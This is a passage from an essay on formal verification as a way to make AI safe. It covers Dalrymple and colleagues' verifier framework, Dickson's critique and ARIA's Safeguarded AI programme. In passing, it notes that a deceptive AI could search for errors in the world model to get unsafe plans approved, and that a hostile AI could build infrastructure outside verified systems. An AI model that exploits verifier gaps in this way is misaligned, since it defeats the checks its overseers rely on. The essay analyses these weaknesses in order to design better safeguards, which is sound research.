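The world model is the hardest of these to check, because no proof can establish that it matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what an imperfect one costs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

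(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1 percent, that is 90 percent after 105 steps and 37 percent after 1,000.

The formula is useful only if ε also holds for the plans that the AI chooses, which is doubtful. Suppose an AI considers a million plans that would achieve its goal. Only 100 are safe, and because of errors in the world model, the verifier also accepts 0.1 percent of the unsafe ones. It then accepts 100 safe plans and about 1,000 unsafe ones, so about ten out of eleven approved plans are unsafe. This happens even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a deceptive AI could search for the model's errors directly. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect in specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises against that measure.

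### From tests to proofs

The proposal covers guarantees of very different strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A trained black-box simulator; causal models that experts have audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics; specifications that hold in every possible world |
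| Specification | None | Plain language that an AI interprets; exact rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Standard tests; automated searches for failures | A proved limit on the chance of failure; a proof short enough for people to read |

For strong guarantees, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier from the top three of its eleven levels. The lowest of those three requires at least a known limit on how much the search has left uncovered. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, because it also allows an estimate of the risk that converges on a true upper bound as computing time grows. Such an estimate could still be much too low when somebody relies on it.

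One of the middle levels for specifications states a rule such as "never injure a human" in formal logic but uses a neural network to classify what counts as a human, which brings the network back into the trusted computing base (TCB).

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating code to stabilising the climate. One screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxins, and to accept beneficial ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the AI has to show that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

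Dalrymple's co-authors Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed something narrower in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals tampering. They would then combine these into larger machines whose proofs build on those of the parts. The plan starts with hardware because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. The results might include a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one location, expire after a set time or can be switched off remotely.

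Proving that the machine enforces a ban on particular pathogens is much easier than proving that it enforces a ban on harm. The machine can compare each order with a list, and the proof has to cover only the comparison and the machine. The ban offers no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace some neural networks with ordinary code that can be verified. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned it into Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition, unlike recognising a pedestrian, also has an exact specification. Tegmark nevertheless argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds, much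 as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs won't protect against the major AI threats in the near future. A proof that a drone can never hurt anybody would be worth a great deal of money, so if one were practical, somebody would probably have produced it already.

Proofs are about symbols, and Dickson uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars to show how much of the physical world they leave out. Engineers had verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor would not break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50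 percent to about 40 percent.

Dickson doubts that anyone can build the model for biology. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one "minimal" cell, which is far simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much simulation, even if every cell were that simple.

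The simulation would also need the body's exact starting state. In 2024, researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain after several years of work. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Dickson criticizes them for leaving such a serious problem in a footnote, though they do suggest inferring those facts from data and allowing for uncertainty.

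Misinformation and persuasion lack a specification too. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so truth is not a sufficient test. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so the developer doesn't know whose mind to model.

Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would have to check that the proof describes the machine they have and not a similar one with a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

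The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is even more pessimistic about biology, estimating that the DNA proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider this a substitute for making AI itself safe.

### Conservative models and narrower claims

One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that simulating whole human bodies was never the plan, because a synthesiser can be checked for particular pathogens. That is a fair defence of the narrow proposal, but not of the broader one by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specification covers any sequence that could be used to cause harm.

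Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a way to handle the complexity of human beings. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do, and the verifier must then prove safety for each possibility. The braking proof treated the learned controller the same way, by allowing it any acceleration.

This works well for a pedestrian because people can only move so fast. Suppose someone stands 2 m from a car's lane and can move at up to 2 m/s, so they need at least a second to reach it. Ignoring reaction time and the car's length, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can always either stop in time or get past first if it travels below 12 m/s (43 km/h), so nobody needs to predict whether the person will step out. The drawback is a speed limit near every pavement, which falls to about 17 km/h for someone who might sprint at 5 m/s.

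The proposal works badly as a guard against persuasion. If readers might do anything after reading any message, the verifier must reject even a soup recipe, because someone might respond to it with violence. To approve anything, the designers have to rule out some reactions, and then the proof depends on a claim about psychology. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the message doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to model how the message affects the reader.

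Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can only carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, so accurate models must be possible. But an AI may have an accurate model that no human can read, and they concede that accuracy and readability may conflict. The AI can also correct its plan as it goes and needs only one route to succeed, whereas the proof has to cover every route.

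They add that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps a regulator who wants to challenge an assumption, but it doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to hold.

In the discussion below the essay, Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits that build on them. Another commenter objected that people who knew only those laws could not predict how water freezes under pressure, because scientists use experiments to choose their approximations. A third thought that a hypothetical computer with unlimited power would predict the freezing point correctly. Both may be correct, but a real verifier has limited computing power, so it has to use the approximations.

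Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. This also answers objections based on general theorems about the limits of verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), for example, proves a limit that applies to every sound verifier of a standard kind, however much computing power it has. A gatekeeper can work within that limit by refusing whatever it can't verify. The gatekeeper may then refuse many useful things, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to approve unsafe ones.

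Some properties are hard to state even for software. One participant in the discussion gave the example of a program that sends an old version of the MySQL database a series of innocent requests that trigger an unknown bug. Programmers can prove that their own program doesn't crash, but to prove that it never harms another system, they would need a model of every system it might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

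When asked whether this approach could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the more modest aim of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. Software, cryptography and hardware would come with proofs that a specified class of attackers can't break them. Another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

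Dickson expected AI to become good at proofs but not at modelling the world, at least not before it was superintelligent, when its help would come too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The cheap machine-written proofs produced in 2026 bear out both predictions about theorem proving. They also weaken Dickson's argument that human-level AI would merely add more experts, because the agents work so much faster than people. But proving theorems faster doesn't supply measurements of the physical world, such as the state of a person's cells.

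Shorter time horizons would make both modelling and proof easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and switching to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again by the end. Among the formal methods for language-model agents, only runtime monitoring has demonstrated production use, according to Dantas and colleagues, and its guarantees already cover only one step or a few. They also cite a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely.

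### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, began trying to put these ideas into practice in 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, initially under Dalrymple, planned "gatekeepers" that would let an AI act only with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations in business and safety-critical work would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. In June 2025 it was seeking a single team to lead the machine-learning part, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

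ARIA then cancelled that part. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026 by the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it is starting with cybersecurity because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet instead of dedicated wires, and because results come faster in information technology than in other fields. There is a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, where verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew.

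ARIA is still pursuing world models. It funds a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and Knightian uncertainty, and hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. Ammann accepts some of the critics' points, saying that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need better tools to examine those. Ammann also lists an open problem that Dickson raised, which is whether a proof describes the system in front of the buyer. The programme ends in late 2027.

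Others have narrowed their focus in the same way. By late 2025, a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI had turned more explicitly to AI security, as *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) announced. In June 2026, a RAND report examined whether formal methods could do much to secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, verification is likely to protect a substantial share of vulnerable components but not to remove every risk.

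Keystone, one of the projects that ARIA now funds, shows how much the goal has changed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes its plan to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software uses elaborate shortcuts to save time and memory, such as reusing work when two requests begin with the same text. A mistake in them could bring down the service or expose one customer's data to another. The researchers want to prove that the fast version still behaves as specified by a much simpler mathematical function. That function can be written down exactly, so the project needs no theory of human behaviour. The proof would cover how the server runs the model, but not whether the model's answers are safe to follow.
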